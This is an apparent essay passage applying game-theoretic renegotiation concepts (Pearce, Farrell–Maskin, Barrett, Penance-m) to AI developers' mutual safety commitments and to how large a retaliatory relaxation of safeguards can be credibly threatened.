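*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* (Pearce 1987) accounts for the effect of forgiveness in its definition. Players will not switch to a new plan if, at some later point in it, they would all want to start it again. Suppose B lapses and then proposes that they begin again, with 3 each and a matching punishment for the next lapse. After the next lapse, both will again want to start over. A therefore cannot rely on B's proposal, because the plan's benefits depend on punishments that the players would always cancel.

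This does not make every punishment credible. Suppose for now that A and B consider only matching punishments that last a whole number of rounds. B gains 2 by lapsing, and each round of mutual relaxation costs it 2, discounted for delay:

One round: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6

Two rounds: 0.8 × 2 + 0.64 × 2 = 2.88

Two rounds of relaxation are the shortest punishment that deters B. If the original plan called for permanent relaxation, A and B could agree to cut it to two rounds and to treat later lapses the same way, and they could rely on that agreement because two rounds are enough to deter. They could not cut it to one round for this and later lapses, because one round would not deter B. On Pearce's reasoning, the two-round punishment therefore survives renegotiation, even though each developer's continuation payoff is 2.28 and both would prefer 3. Two rounds deter B once δ reaches about 0.62.

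The two rounds of punishment leave A worse off than B. A already lost 3 in the round when B lapsed and loses another 2.88 during the punishment, so it ends 5.88 worse off than if B had never lapsed. B also loses 2.88 but keeps its gain of 2, so it ends 0.88 worse off. Under one round of penance, B loses 2.4 and A recovers 1.6, which leaves A 1.4 worse off overall and B 0.4 worse off.

Penance also weakens the case for the matching punishment. Once A and B know about penance, they can drop the two rounds of mutual relaxation and switch to a plan that starts with mutual restraint and punishes the next lapse with penance. They can rely on this plan because they will not both want to restart it when penance is required, since A will want its payoff of 5. The plan also gives each of them 3 immediately. So under Pearce's definition, mutual relaxation is a credible punishment only if the developers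 have no workable form of penance.

Pearce's reasoning makes a larger difference for the earlier case in which A is safety-minded and relaxing alone is worth only 2.5 to it. Under Farrell and Maskin's test, A always forgives, since B's penance would leave it with 2.9 instead of 3. But if forgiving once means forgiving every time, A is comparing 2.9 with a slide towards mutual relaxation at 1, so it has good reason to insist on the penance, as long as no milder version would deter B. The plan would also have to penalise A for quietly failing to punish, since A would get 3 in that round by keeping its safeguards. The earlier conclusion that a developer worried about its own models cannot make a credible threat therefore depends on which definition is right.

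Penance works badly among price-setting firms. Safronov (2025), in *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, describes a newer model, developed with Strulovici, that leads to a rule much like Pearce's. The players agree on efficient cooperation whenever they get a chance to talk, and they talk as often as they can without making cooperation impossible, so the punishment is the shortest that still deters cheating. In a cartel, the punishment is a price war. The shorter the war, the larger the share of profit each firm needs to keep it from undercutting the others, so the war must be long enough that these shares don't add up to more than the total profit. Each firm's payoff is proportional to what it could gain by cheating. Safronov adds that renegotiation "has no bite" in a prisoner's dilemma, because the players do not need a wasteful punishment.

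### Players with equal bargaining power

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993), in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, consider symmetric games, where every player has the same options and payoffs. In a 1989 working paper, they say that bargaining power is presumably the same for all players in such a game, whatever its source. They infer that a player can credibly object to a punishment if some other self-enforcing agreement would leave no player that badly off after any history. They therefore compare two plans by the lowest continuation payoff that any player ever gets under each.

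That figure is 2.28 for two rounds of mutual relaxation and 2.4 for one round of penance, so either developer could object to the mutual relaxation. B could object to the penance as well if the developers are able to use a lottery. Suppose that after each round of mutual relaxation a random draw restores both developers' safeguards with probability 3/4, and otherwise they relax for another round and draw again. Each developer's continuation payoff, w, then satisfies:

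w = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × w)

This gives w = 2.5, just low enough to deter a lapse. Nobody falls below 2.5 under this plan, while B falls to 2.4 under a full round of penance. The result is close to the reverse of Farrell and Maskin's, because a carefully measured matching punishment survives and B has a valid complaint against the penance. At other values of δ, the mildest punishment that deters a lapse leaves the offender with 5 − 2/δ. This equals 1 when δ is 1/2, which means permanent relaxation, and about 2.78 when δ is 0.9.

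Abreu and colleagues also find that, under modest assumptions, the solutions are strongly symmetric. Ramey and Watson (1999), in *Conditioning Institutions and Renegotiation*, define strong symmetry to mean that both players are supposed to take the same action after any given history. Penance is not symmetric in this way. Still, the rule about objections does not exclude every kind of penance in A and B's game. If A relaxes with probability 5/6 during the penance round, and B can verify that probability, B's continuation payoff is also 2.5, so B has nothing to object to.

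B may not be entitled to equal treatment after breaking an agreement. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, study agreements enforced partly by fines, which can leave an offender with very little and its victim with a great deal. They consider the objection that an offender might find this unfair and refuse to pay, even if refusing leaves it worse off. They doubt that it is unfair, since the offender entered the agreement voluntarily and then broke it. I find that persuasive when the lapse was deliberate, but less so when B believes that its lapse was an accident or that A misread what happened.

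### What happens when one developer refuses to renegotiate

The definitions so far set conditions for a credible agreement without modelling the negotiation in which players might change it. Safronov and Strulovici call this approach axiomatic and include papers by Geir Asheim (1991) and by James Bergin and Bentley MacLeod (1993) in it. They credit Asheim, among others, with stressing that which proposals players find acceptable can depend on what has already happened. For example, players might welcome an offer to cooperate at the start of a game but reject it after a lapse.

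In Safronov and Strulovici's model, making an offer is a move in the game. At the end of a round, one player chosen at random may be able to propose a new plan, which takes effect if the other player accepts. If the other player refuses, what the two do next can depend on who made the proposal.

This can protect a punishment that both players dislike. Suppose A and B are about to begin two rounds of mutual relaxation, worth 2.28 to each, and B could propose an immediate return to restraint, worth 3 to each. Suppose also that both expect anyone who makes such a proposal and is refused to do two rounds of penance. A would refuse, because refusing gives it 3.72 instead of 3. B would then get 1.92, less than the 2.28 it would get by saying nothing, so B does not propose. A would face the same problem if it made the offer. Safronov and Strulovici compare this to bribery, where a person who rejects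 and exposes a bribe may be rewarded and the person who offered it punished. They also consider a player who begs the other to ignore the rules just this once. The other player can still profit by refusing, because the plea is itself a proposal.

They find that when players are very patient and can make proposals often, each player's lowest possible payoff is the larger of what it can secure alone and what it gets in its opponent's favourite outcome. B can secure 1 alone and gets 0 in A's favourite outcome, where A relaxes and B does not, so B's minimum is 1. A's minimum is also 1. Any feasible outcome worth more than 1 to both can survive, including outcomes with long spells of mutual relaxation.

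If A is instead safety-minded, its favourite outcome is mutual restraint, which gives B 3, so B's minimum rises to 3. Nothing could reward A for refusing B's offer to restore restraint. The outcomes that are sure to survive give B more than 3, as in the earlier agreement that let B relax alone in one round out of five. In this case, a model that allows many wasteful punishments gives the same result as Farrell and Maskin's definition, not Pearce's.

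Safronov and Strulovici (2018) conclude in *Contestable Norms* that, in general, more inefficiency can persist when the players' interests conflict more. In a game where one outcome is best for everyone, a player gains nothing by rejecting a proposal to move there. But if the players can pay each other, they can fine whoever proposes the move and reward whoever rejects it, which can help keep a bad arrangement in place.

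For AI developers, the weak point is the shared understanding that an offer of peace is an offence. Governments and the public would be more likely to praise a developer that proposed restoring everyone's safeguards than to punish it, and its rival would have to explain why it refused the offer and then exploited it.

### When bargaining ends in disagreement

Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, also model the talks directly, but they rule out this kind of retaliation. One of their axioms is that play after a disagreement should not depend on how bargaining broke down, so B cannot end up worse off for having made the offer.

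In an earlier draft, Miller and Watson describe a model in which each round begins with talks, and the players can pay each other. If the players agree, they choose the plan with the highest combined payoff and divide the gain from agreeing according to their bargaining power. If they don't agree, nobody pays anything and they follow a default plan for that round, which may be bad for both. Miller and Watson cite strikes and lockouts as evidence that people in a dispute behave wastefully. In their model, though, the players always agree, and the default plan determines the terms.

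Suppose A and B have equal bargaining power, and the default after B's lapse is two rounds of mutual relaxation. Without a deal, each would get 2.28. A deal to restore restraint raises the total from 4.56 to 6. They split the gain equally, so each gets 3, and B loses nothing by having lapsed. A longer period of mutual relaxation would not change this, because it would worsen both bargaining positions equally.

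Now suppose the default is one round of penance, which gives A 3.4 and B 2.4. Skipping it would raise their combined payoff by 0.2. They split this gain equally, so A ends with 3.5 and B with 2.5, and B's payoff is just low enough to deter it from lapsing. Both developers keep their safeguards throughout, and B compensates A for the lapse. The prisoner's dilemma in Miller and Watson's draft works the same way, with one-sided play as the default and a payment as the settlement. The model assumes that rival AI developers have an acceptable way to compensate each other, perhaps with money or computing power.

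The table gives each definition's verdict for the original payoffs.

| Definition | Two rounds of mutual relaxation | One round of penance |
|---|---|---|
| WRP, or internal consistency | Not credible | Credible |
| Pearce | Credible only if penance is unavailable and no milder punishment would deter | Credible |
| Abreu and colleagues | Open to objection, though a milder lottery version is credible | Open to objection if the lottery version is possible |
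| Safronov and Strulovici | Can be credible if a refused proposer is punished | Credible |
| Miller and Watson, equal bargaining power | No deterrent, because both settle at 3 | Deters, with B paying to avoid it |

### How much a single act of forgiveness gives away

A weakness of WRP is its assumption that forgiveness doesn't affect what happens later. A and B compare 2.28 from carrying out the punishment with 3 from cancelling it, but they get 3 only if B keeps its safeguards from then on. If B concludes that punishments will always be cancelled, cancelling leads to 1 each, so they do better to sit through two rounds of mutual relaxation for 2.28. Farrell and Maskin answer that players who could agree on cooperation before a lapse can do so again. This explains how A and B might return to mutual restraint, but not why B would stay there.

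In *Reneging and Renegotiation*, Rabin addresses a related omission by assuming that a player who cheats early in a game will probably be distrusted when it later promises not to cheat. In some games this assumption allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach does, and in others it rules out efficient outcomes even for very patient players. A developer that doubts B's word has a reason to reject an apology that would look attractive in the simple model.

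Pearce's approach has a different weakness, which appears after a lapse. A and B are supposed to run with weak safeguards for two rounds, knowing that they could both do better by stopping today. The punishment cannot undo the lapse, so it serves only to preserve a precedent. Either developer can argue that this case is special and that the next lapse will be treated strictly. Pearce's argument works only if both developers regard this lapse and the next as the same kind of event, which is hard to maintain when every lapse involves a new model, different risks and a different excuse.

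In Ramey and Watson's example of how outsiders could help, society labels a relationship "dysfunctional" once one partner has taken advantage of the other, and keeps the label until they have gone through a round of mutual non-cooperation. The partners cannot change the label themselves. If they base their behaviour on it alone, they have no better plan to switch to while it lasts. But if they can reinterpret their own history, they can always find grounds for starting again, and the threat no longer deters them. For A and B, the label would have to last two rounds, and some outside body would have to apply it without listening to either developer's reasons for an exception. That body would be insisting on two rounds of weak safeguards that both developers wanted to end, which a body concerned with safety would find hard to justify.

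## How large a relaxation can be threatened credibly

So far A and B have had only two options, full safeguards and relaxed ones. In practice a developer can often loosen its safeguards a little, for instance by shortening a testing period, so A also has to decide how large a relaxation to threaten. The relaxation has to be large enough to deter B from lapsing, but small enough that B believes A would carry it out despite the danger to A itself.

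The model below is an illustration built for this question. It does not come from published work, and nobody has estimated its coefficients. Let r be a developer's relaxation, from 0 (full safeguards) to 1 (none). In each round A's payoff is

r_A − 1.5 r_B − 1.25 (r_A + r_B)²

and B's is the same with the letters swapped. Mutual restraint now gives each developer 0, where the earlier game gave it 3.

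The first term is A's private gain from relaxing, such as lower costs and earlier releases. The second is its competitive loss when B relaxes. The coefficient of 1.5 means that relaxing hurts the rival more than it helps the developer that relaxes. If the coefficient were below 1, both developers would do better with slightly relaxed safeguards than with full ones, so they would have no reason to agree on full ones. The last term is the risk of a disaster that would hurt both developers, whichever caused it. Because the total relaxation is squared, doubling it quadruples the risk. This would fit developers that give up their least useful safeguards first.

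Recent models of AI competition make similar assumptions. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and both firms face the same risk of disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms choose any speed between a pause and a full race, but its risk grows at a steady or slowing rate as the leading firm's capability rises further above a safety threshold. Capability above a threshold is not the same as relaxation, but the difference in how risk grows matters because the upper limit derived below depends on accelerating risk.

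The table gives the payoffs when one developer relaxes and the other keeps full safeguards.

| Relaxation by one developer | Its own payoff | The other's payoff | Part of each payoff due to shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.80 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −2.00 | −0.80 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −2.75 | −1.25 |

### The smallest relaxation that deters B

If B relaxes alone by r, it gets r − 1.25r². This payoff changes with r at a rate of 1 − 2.5r, which is positive below r = 0.4 and negative above it. B therefore gains most from a lapse of 0.4, which is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

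Suppose the response is one round of penance, with A relaxing by p. The penance costs B 1.5p + 1.25p². With δ at 0.8, B has no reason to lapse if

0.8 × (1.5p + 1.25p²) ≥ 0.2

which requires p to be at least 0.148, or about 0.15. A can therefore deter a lapse of 0.4 with a response less than half as large. Each unit of A's relaxation costs B at least 1.5, while each unit of its own brings it at most 1.

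B must also be willing to accept the penance. If A relaxes by 0.15, B's best alternative is to relax by 0.25, bringing the total to 0.4. B would then get −0.175 instead of −0.253, a gain of about 0.08. But if refusing restarts the penance, B loses 0.253 a round later, equivalent to losing about 0.20 now. This exceeds the gain from refusing, so B accepts.

During B's penance, A would also gain about 0.08 by relaxing by 0.4 instead of 0.15, and it would do so if the agreement set no limit. The plan therefore has to treat any relaxation beyond 0.15 as a lapse by A, followed by a penance for A. A would lose 0.20 as a result, which is enough to hold it to 0.15.

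### The largest relaxation A would carry out

A prefers the penance to an immediate return to restraint as long as p − 1.25p² is at least 0, which holds when p is at most 0.8. Above 0.8, the danger A creates for itself outweighs what it gains, and A would accept B's apology at once. Dropping all safeguards (p = 1) would leave A with −0.25, so B could ignore a threat to do so.

One round of penance is therefore weakly renegotiation-proof for any p between about 0.15 and 0.8, but the upper part of this range is fragile. A's payoff peaks at p = 0.4, so if the plan calls for 0.6, both developers would prefer 0.4. A would get 0.2 instead of 0.15, and B would lose 0.8 instead of 1.35. The WRP test doesn't account for this because a plan for 0.6 has no continuation at 0.4. Two developers who can talk after a lapse would surely think of switching to 0.4, so that is the more realistic ceiling.

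The punishment also has both a lower and an upper limit in Farrell and Maskin's example of two firms choosing how much to produce. The punishing firm has to produce enough to hurt the offender without ruining its own profits. If the firms have agreed to split the profit equally by producing 0.5 each, Farrell and Maskin's inequalities require the punisher to produce between about 0.59 and 1.71 while the offender produces nothing.

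Matching punishments have no such range. If both developers relax by the same r, each gets

r − 1.5r − 1.25 × (2r)² = −0.5r − 5r²

which is below 0 for every r above 0. Both would prefer to cancel even a very small matching punishment, so it fails the WRP test at every size.

A would not even benefit from relaxing while B does. With B at 0.4, total relaxation is already at the level where A's private gain from a little more would equal its loss from the added risk. If A relaxes by s, it is worse off by 1.25s². In the earlier game, A preferred relaxing to holding back alone, but here the danger from B's lapse removes that incentive. A gains from relaxing only after B has restored its safeguards. This is awkward for a relaxation clause, since a company would find it much easier to explain loosening its safeguards while a rival is behaving badly than after the rival has stopped.

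### How the range moves

If the risk coefficient is 5 instead of 1.25, every threshold is a quarter as large. The most tempting lapse is 0.1, worth 0.05. A needs a p of about 0.04 to deter it and would rather forgive it than set p above 0.2. In general, A's limit on p is 1 divided by the risk coefficient.

The risk coefficient would probably rise as models became more capable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In its baseline scenario, which uses assumed numbers, the race takes 18 months at full speed. Three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the climb in capability, which lasts about 3 months. If danger rises that steeply, a clause that permits a relaxation of 0.3 could be credible when a company writes it but lose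 its credibility by the time the company most needs it. In the model used here, the clause stops being credible once the risk coefficient passes about 3.3.

In this model, a higher coefficient never removes B's temptation entirely, because the first small step away from full safeguards adds almost no risk. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rival stops. B would then have no temptation for A to deter.

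If risk rises in proportion to relaxation, A's upper limit disappears. Suppose the last term is 0.5 (r_A + r_B). A developer that relaxes alone then gains 0.5 per unit, however much it relaxes, so the most tempting lapse is to drop all safeguards, for a gain of 0.5. A needs a p of about 0.31 to deter this and would willingly carry out any relaxation up to 1. The case for an upper limit therefore depends on the assumption that the last safeguards a developer gives up matter much more than the first. This seems plausible for layered protections, where a failure has to get past several of them.

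Patience affects only the lower end of the range. The smallest relaxation that deters is about 0.13 when δ is 0.9 and about 0.22 when δ is 0.5.

Relaxing might also damage A's reputation by a fixed amount, however slight the relaxation, because customers, employees or regulators might react more to the announcement than to its details. If this loss is 0.1 and the other coefficients return to their original values, A gets p − 1.25p² − 0.1 from the penance, which is positive only when p is between about 0.12 and 0.68. A very small relaxation is then no longer credible, because the loss of reputation exceeds what A gains from relaxing.

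If B suffers the same reputational loss when it lapses, its best lapse is worth only 0.1, and a p of about 0.08 would deter it. A would not carry out a relaxation that small, so the smallest workable one is about 0.12. But the developers most worried about their reputation for safety may face rivals who have none to lose. If only A suffers the loss, it still needs 0.15 to deter B, and it is now willing to carry out relaxations only up to 0.68. If the loss were above 0.2, A would not want to carry out any relaxation, like the safety-minded developer described earlier.

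### Longer but gentler

A can also spread the penance over several rounds. With two rounds, B loses 1.5p + 1.25p² in each, discounted by 0.8 in the first and 0.64 in the second, so a p of about 0.086 is enough to deter a lapse. With three rounds, a p of about 0.065 is enough.

B might not serve these penances, however. If a refusal only restarts the penance, B can relax now in exchange for one extra round at the end. The longer the penance, the later that extra round comes and the more B discounts it. B also gains more by refusing a gentler penance, because the shared risk is lower and B has more room to relax. With δ at 0.8, the thresholds are as follows.

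| Rounds of penance | Needed to deter a lapse | Needed for B to accept the penance | Smallest workable relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.148 | 0.092 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

Two rounds therefore allow a smaller relaxation than one round does, but three rounds require a larger relaxation than two. More patience would allow a smaller relaxation, but only down to p = 0.08. Below that, B gets more than 0 by relaxing in every round of its punishment, so it would rather be punished forever than return to restraint.

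A can avoid this limit by responding more harshly to refusal. Suppose A plans two rounds at 0.086 but responds to a refusal with a single round at 0.2. B would gain about 0.12 now by refusing but lose more than that in the harsher round, even after counting the second mild round it avoids. B therefore accepts, and A never has to use the harsher response if both follow the plan.

A longer penance does not necessarily make anyone safer. With the squared risk term, and ignoring discounting, two rounds at 0.086 add about a third less shared risk than one round at 0.148. Two rounds at 0.105, the level A needs if it can only restart the penance, add almost the same shared risk as the single round. If harm to the public rises in proportion to relaxation, even two rounds at 0.086 are slightly worse than the single round, because 2 × 0.086 is more than 0.148. The longer penance also gives B a second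 chance to ask A to relent, and if A suffers its reputational loss of 0.1 in every round, it would no longer want to carry out either two-round version.

### Why A should stay near the lower end

None of these payoffs includes harm to the public. The shared risk term covers only the two developers' own losses from a disaster, such as lost business or a forced shutdown. Other people could lose far more, and they have no say when A and B decide which punishments are acceptable. Gan's benchmark, in which labs coordinate on one pace to maximise their combined payoff, also leaves out losses beyond the labs' own stakes, as well as consumers' gains, so it is not a social optimum.

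Renegotiation-proofness does not protect against this, because outsiders might want to cancel a punishment that A insists on. If public harm grows like the shared risk term, a penance at 0.15 adds about a seventh as much harm as B's lapse at 0.4. A penance at 0.8 adds four times as much harm as the lapse, which makes it a poor way to uphold a safety standard.

The size of the threat matters because A may punish B by mistake, after misreading an ambiguous release or acting on a false report. B loses about 0.25 from a mistaken penance at 0.15 and 2 from one at 0.8. B is also more likely to refuse a heavy penance for something it did not do, and then both developers may end up relaxed. If A never made mistakes, it might as well choose a frightening threat, since a threat that works is never carried out.

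The trigger also gives A a motive to accuse the other developer of lapses. If the clause allows a relaxation of 0.4, invoking it is worth 0.2 to A, exactly as much as A's most tempting lapse, which the agreement forbids. Capping the relaxation at 0.15 cuts this gain to about 0.12, so a cap like the one in OpenAI's policy at least limits the problem.

Pearce's reasoning also favours milder punishments. A threat of 0.8 would quickly fall to 0.4, which is still enough to deter the next lapse. Once B had lapsed, A would resist cuts below 0.4, since A gains from a larger relaxation. Before any lapse, however, neither developer knows which of them will have to do penance. Every penance harms the offender more than it benefits the other developer, so two similar developers writing the rules in advance would choose the mildest penance that deters lapses.

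Beshkar (2010) reaches a similar conclusion about tariffs in *Optimal remedies in international trade agreements*, which considers governments that sometimes face strong domestic pressure to protect an industry and can hide how strong that pressure is. A government hurt by another's tariff usually has to compensate itself by raising its own tariffs, which wastes some of the gains from trade. The best agreement therefore allows retaliation that is less than proportional to the breach. It must still allow some, because otherwise governments would exaggerate the pressure they were under. This differs from the standard of "equivalent" countermeasures in world trade law, whose economic meaning Grossman and Sykes discuss in *'Optimal' Retaliation in the WTO*.

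The comparison with safeguards is imperfect because Beshkar's agreement is meant to permit some breaches. A government under enough pressure can gain more from a breach than its partner loses, whereas no lapse in the developers' model has this effect. The objection to wasteful retaliation still applies to both, and it is stronger for safeguards if much of the waste falls on outsiders.

A cannot realistically aim for full compensation. It loses 0.8 from B's lapse and can gain at most 0.2 in each round of penance. With δ at 0.8, A would have to relax alone by 0.4 in every later round, forever, to make up its loss.

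### Matching the response to the lapse

A single penance of 0.15 deters lapses of every size, since none is worth more than 0.2 to B, but it is harsher than necessary for small ones. A lapse of 0.1 is worth only 0.0875 to B, and a penance of about 0.07 would deter it. A lapse of 0.2 would require a penance of about 0.11.

*Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game* (Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou, 2011) proposes a proportional rule for countries that share the work of cutting emissions. If a country falls short, it must cut more in the next period, depending on how far its shortfall exceeds the average, and the others cut less. Small accidental shortfalls then bring small responses, and errors do not build up over time. A graded rule also works in the developers' model if A treats any refusal of penance as a new lapse and responds according to its size.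 B then never gains by refusing, because it gets less from a lapse during penance than it would from the same lapse under restraint.

The climate rule also keeps total cuts at the best level during a punishment, because the other countries reduce their effort only by as much as the offender increases its own. No other plan could then be better for everyone, so the rule is renegotiation-proof. Suppose B could be punished in the same way, by going 0.1 beyond full safeguards while A relaxed by 0.1. The shared risk would not change. B would lose 0.25, which is just enough to deter a lapse, and A would gain 0.25.

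This works for emissions because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Safeguards are less interchangeable. If A weakens its protection against the theft of a dangerous model, extra testing at B does not make that model harder to steal. B could perhaps lend A security staff or pay for outside research, but this would work only for relaxations that such help could offset.

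Rules that match the response to the lapse are harder to write and give the developers more to argue about. When players move at the same time, one punishment for each offender is generally enough for ordinary subgame-perfect equilibrium. *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2017) shows that this may not be enough when players move in sequence within a round, because some outcomes can then be sustained only if the punishment also depends on the kind of deviation. AI developers often see a rival's release before deciding on their own release, so A may need more than one response.

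### Leaving some room for error

A does not know B's payoffs precisely, and a threat of exactly 0.148 fails if B is slightly more tempted than A thinks. If B's private gain is 1.2 per unit of relaxation instead of 1, its best lapse is worth 0.288, and A needs a p of about 0.2 to deter it. With the original payoffs, A needs a p of about 0.18 if B expects A to notice a lapse only 80% of the time.

A threat that is too weak is worse for A than one that is slightly too strong. B lapses if the threat is too weak, and A loses 0.8, whereas a slight excess hurts A only when something triggers the clause by mistake. A relaxation of 0.2 would deter B even if a lapse were worth 40% more than A had estimated, and each developer would lose 0.05 from the shared risk during the penance instead of about 0.03. I think that loss is reasonable. A relaxation of 0.4 would raise it to 0.2 and would add protection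 only against much larger errors in A's estimate.

This margin survives renegotiation because A's payoff keeps rising until p reaches 0.4, so A would refuse to reduce 0.2 to 0.15 after a lapse, even if B asked. But A's estimate of the danger may also be wrong. If the risk coefficient turns out to be 5, a relaxation of 0.2 leaves A with nothing to gain, and a threat of anything larger is a bluff. A fixed percentage written into a policy could therefore become too large to be credible if the danger proves greater than A estimated.

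### Where the model is too simple

In the model, a lapse benefits B for only one round. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so the firm keeps its head start when it slows down. Suppose a lapse also brings B 0.05 in every later round. The lapse is then worth 0.4 in total, and A needs a relaxation of about 0.27 to deter it, leaving aside any lasting benefit from A's own turn. Some relaxations are also irreversible. If A publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, A cannot take them back when the penance ends.

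The gains may not rise in a straight line either. In Gan's baseline scenario, a lab that halves the share of its computing power devoted to research reaches the end of the race after about 22 months instead of 18. Halving the share doesn't double the time, partly because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Because r combines security, testing, limits on use and delay into one number, it also hides the large difference between giving up a week of delay and giving up a week of security.

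Many safeguards cannot be loosened by degrees. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' safety frameworks often rely on if-then commitments, which call for a particular response when a model reaches a set level of capability. A company with such a framework may have to keep a whole package of protections or drop it. Suppose A can relax only in steps of 0.25. With the original coefficients, one step is enough to deter B, and A would carry it out. With the risk coefficient at 5, even one step exceeds A's limit of 0.2, so A has no credible threat.

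This is a problem when B can relax its safeguards gradually and A cannot. If B can relax only in the same steps as A, it does not matter, because a lapse of 0.25 would leave B worse off as well.

Beshkar offers a partial remedy for responses that are too large. If governments can retaliate only in full proportion to a breach, the best agreement authorises retaliation at random, with a probability below 1. Similarly, if A's only option were to relax by 0.5, a public draw that allowed this about 24% of the time would be enough to deter B under the original coefficients. But a draw doesn't help if relaxing is so dangerous that A would rather forgive B, because A will still want to forgive B when the draw allows it to relax.

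## More than two developers, and a race that may end

Penance works between two developers because A gains from relaxing alone. With more than two, several may relax at once, and each one that does makes punishing less attractive to the others. Economists have studied this problem mainly in climate treaties, where no court can force a country to cut its emissions and the other signatories can threaten little except to stop cutting their own.

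### Barrett's limit on full cooperation

Barrett's working paper *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), published in 1999 as *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*, gives a simple version. Each of N countries either cooperates or defects, and z is the number that cooperate.

A country that defects gets bz.

A country that cooperates gets −c + dz.

In the case of safeguards, c is what a developer gives up by keeping them. Each developer that keeps them provides a benefit of d to those that also keep them and b to those that relax them. Barrett assumes that c is larger than d, that d is at least as large as b, and that a developer acting alone always does better by relaxing its safeguards. All developers would still be better off if they all kept them.

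His punishment extends penance to N players. After one lapse, the offender cooperates for a round while every other country defects. Each punisher then gets b, because only the offender is cooperating. If the punishers readmitted the offender at once, each would get −c + dN. They insist on the punishment only if b is at least that much, which means

N ≤ (b + c)/d

Barrett derives this limit for players who barely discount the future, so more patience does not raise it. The limit arises because a larger group gives up more when it suspends cooperation to punish one member.

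The limit depends on b, c and d. When b and d are 3 and c is 4, only two countries can sustain full cooperation. When b and d are 1 and c is 149, 150 countries can sustain it, but each gives up 149 for benefits worth 150. Barrett concludes that a very large group can sustain full cooperation only when its members gain little from it.

With five developers, b = d = 1 and c = 2.5, full cooperation gives each developer 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. The limit on the number of developers is 3.5, so at most three can sustain full cooperation. If four relaxed their safeguards to punish the fifth, each of the four would get only 1, so they would rather forgive it.

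That leaves a choice between a narrow, deep agreement and a broad, shallow one. In the narrow one, three developers keep full safeguards and get 0.5 each, while the two outsiders get 3 each. The broad one comes from a 2002 article by Barrett, summarised in Fujita and Takashima's *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements* (2016). Every country joins but does less than it could. Their formula caps the payoff per member at b²(N − 1)/c, which is 1.6 here, so each developer keeps 64% of full safeguards. After a lapse, the offender keeps full safeguards for one round while the other four drop to 40%. Each of the four still gets 1.6, so none has a reason to end the punishment early.

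The shallow agreement does slightly better by this arithmetic, with total safeguards equal to those of 3.2 fully restrained developers instead of 3. But adding safeguards across companies assumes they are interchangeable. Two companies with no safeguards could well be more dangerous than five that each keep about two thirds of theirs.

Barrett also asks what would change if countries always honoured the treaties they signed. Nothing would change with these payoffs. Two signatories would lose 0.5 each by keeping safeguards and three would gain 0.5 each, so three sign. A fourth would get 1.5 by joining and 3 by staying out, so it stays out. A law that held developers to their promises would not change that, because the fourth developer has made no promise.

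### Letting only some members punish

Barrett's limit assumes that every other member punishes. Camilla Bretteville Froyn and Jon Hovi dropped that assumption in 2008 with a strategy called Penance-m, in which only m members relax while the offender and everyone else cooperate. The table shows Penance-m applied to the five developers, with δ at 0.8. A lapse raises the offender's payoff from 2.5 to 4, a gain of 1.5.

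| Developers that relax to punish | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to the offender and any others | Enough to deter a lapse? | Would the punishers rather forgive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | No | No |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 2 | −0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | Yes | Yes |

The punishment works only with two punishers (m = 2). A single punisher harms the offender too little, and three harm each other too much. With two, all five developers can keep full safeguards as long as δ is at least 0.75. The proof that Fujita and Takashima reproduce agrees, since it requires m to be more than 1.5 and no more than 2.5 when players are very patient, which leaves only m = 2.

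Asheim, Bretteville Froyn and colleagues (2006) reached a similar result earlier, in *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control*, by dividing the world into two regions. Only countries in the offender's own region punish it, so two regional agreements can together include about twice as many countries as one global agreement. With the payoffs above, six developers could form two groups of three. Five developers could not form two stable groups, because a group of two would have only one member left to punish an offender.

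In *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009), Asheim and Holtsmark extended Penance-m to countries that can choose any level of emissions. They found that if countries are patient enough, they can sustain a fully efficient agreement that includes everyone, so they need not choose between full membership and deep emissions cuts. If punishment comes long after the breach, the members may have to accept smaller cuts.

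These replies to Barrett depend on a weak test, WRP, under which a punishment survives if even one player wants to continue it. The two punishers do, because each gets 3 instead of 2.5, but the two developers that neither lapsed nor punished drop from 2.5 to 0.5. Barrett had considered punishment by only some members in an appendix. He rejected it because he requires that none of the other members prefer to forgive, and those who don't punish would prefer forgiveness.

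He also considers letting the members pay each other, which makes the problem worse. The bystanders lose 2 each from the punishment and the punishers gain only 0.5 each, so the bystanders could pay the punishers a little over 0.5 each to stop. The offender would then escape punishment without paying anything. Ray notes that deals among some of the players become an issue as soon as there are more than two players. Such a deal would not be hard to arrange in an industry where companies share investors, suppliers and customers.

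### When every policy has the same clause

Suppose all five developers adopt a clause that lets them relax when any rival lapses. One lapse would then let the other four relax at once. The last row of the table shows this case, where each punisher gets 1 and all of them would gain by forgiving. If the offender stayed relaxed too, everyone would get 0.

No developer would choose on its own to keep its safeguards. If three others had relaxed and only the offender was keeping its safeguards, a fourth developer would get 1 by relaxing and −0.5 by keeping its own. The four can avoid the worst row only by agreeing to forgive, and a rival that expects them to agree has little to fear. In this example, four relaxation clauses fail to deter a lapse that two would deter.

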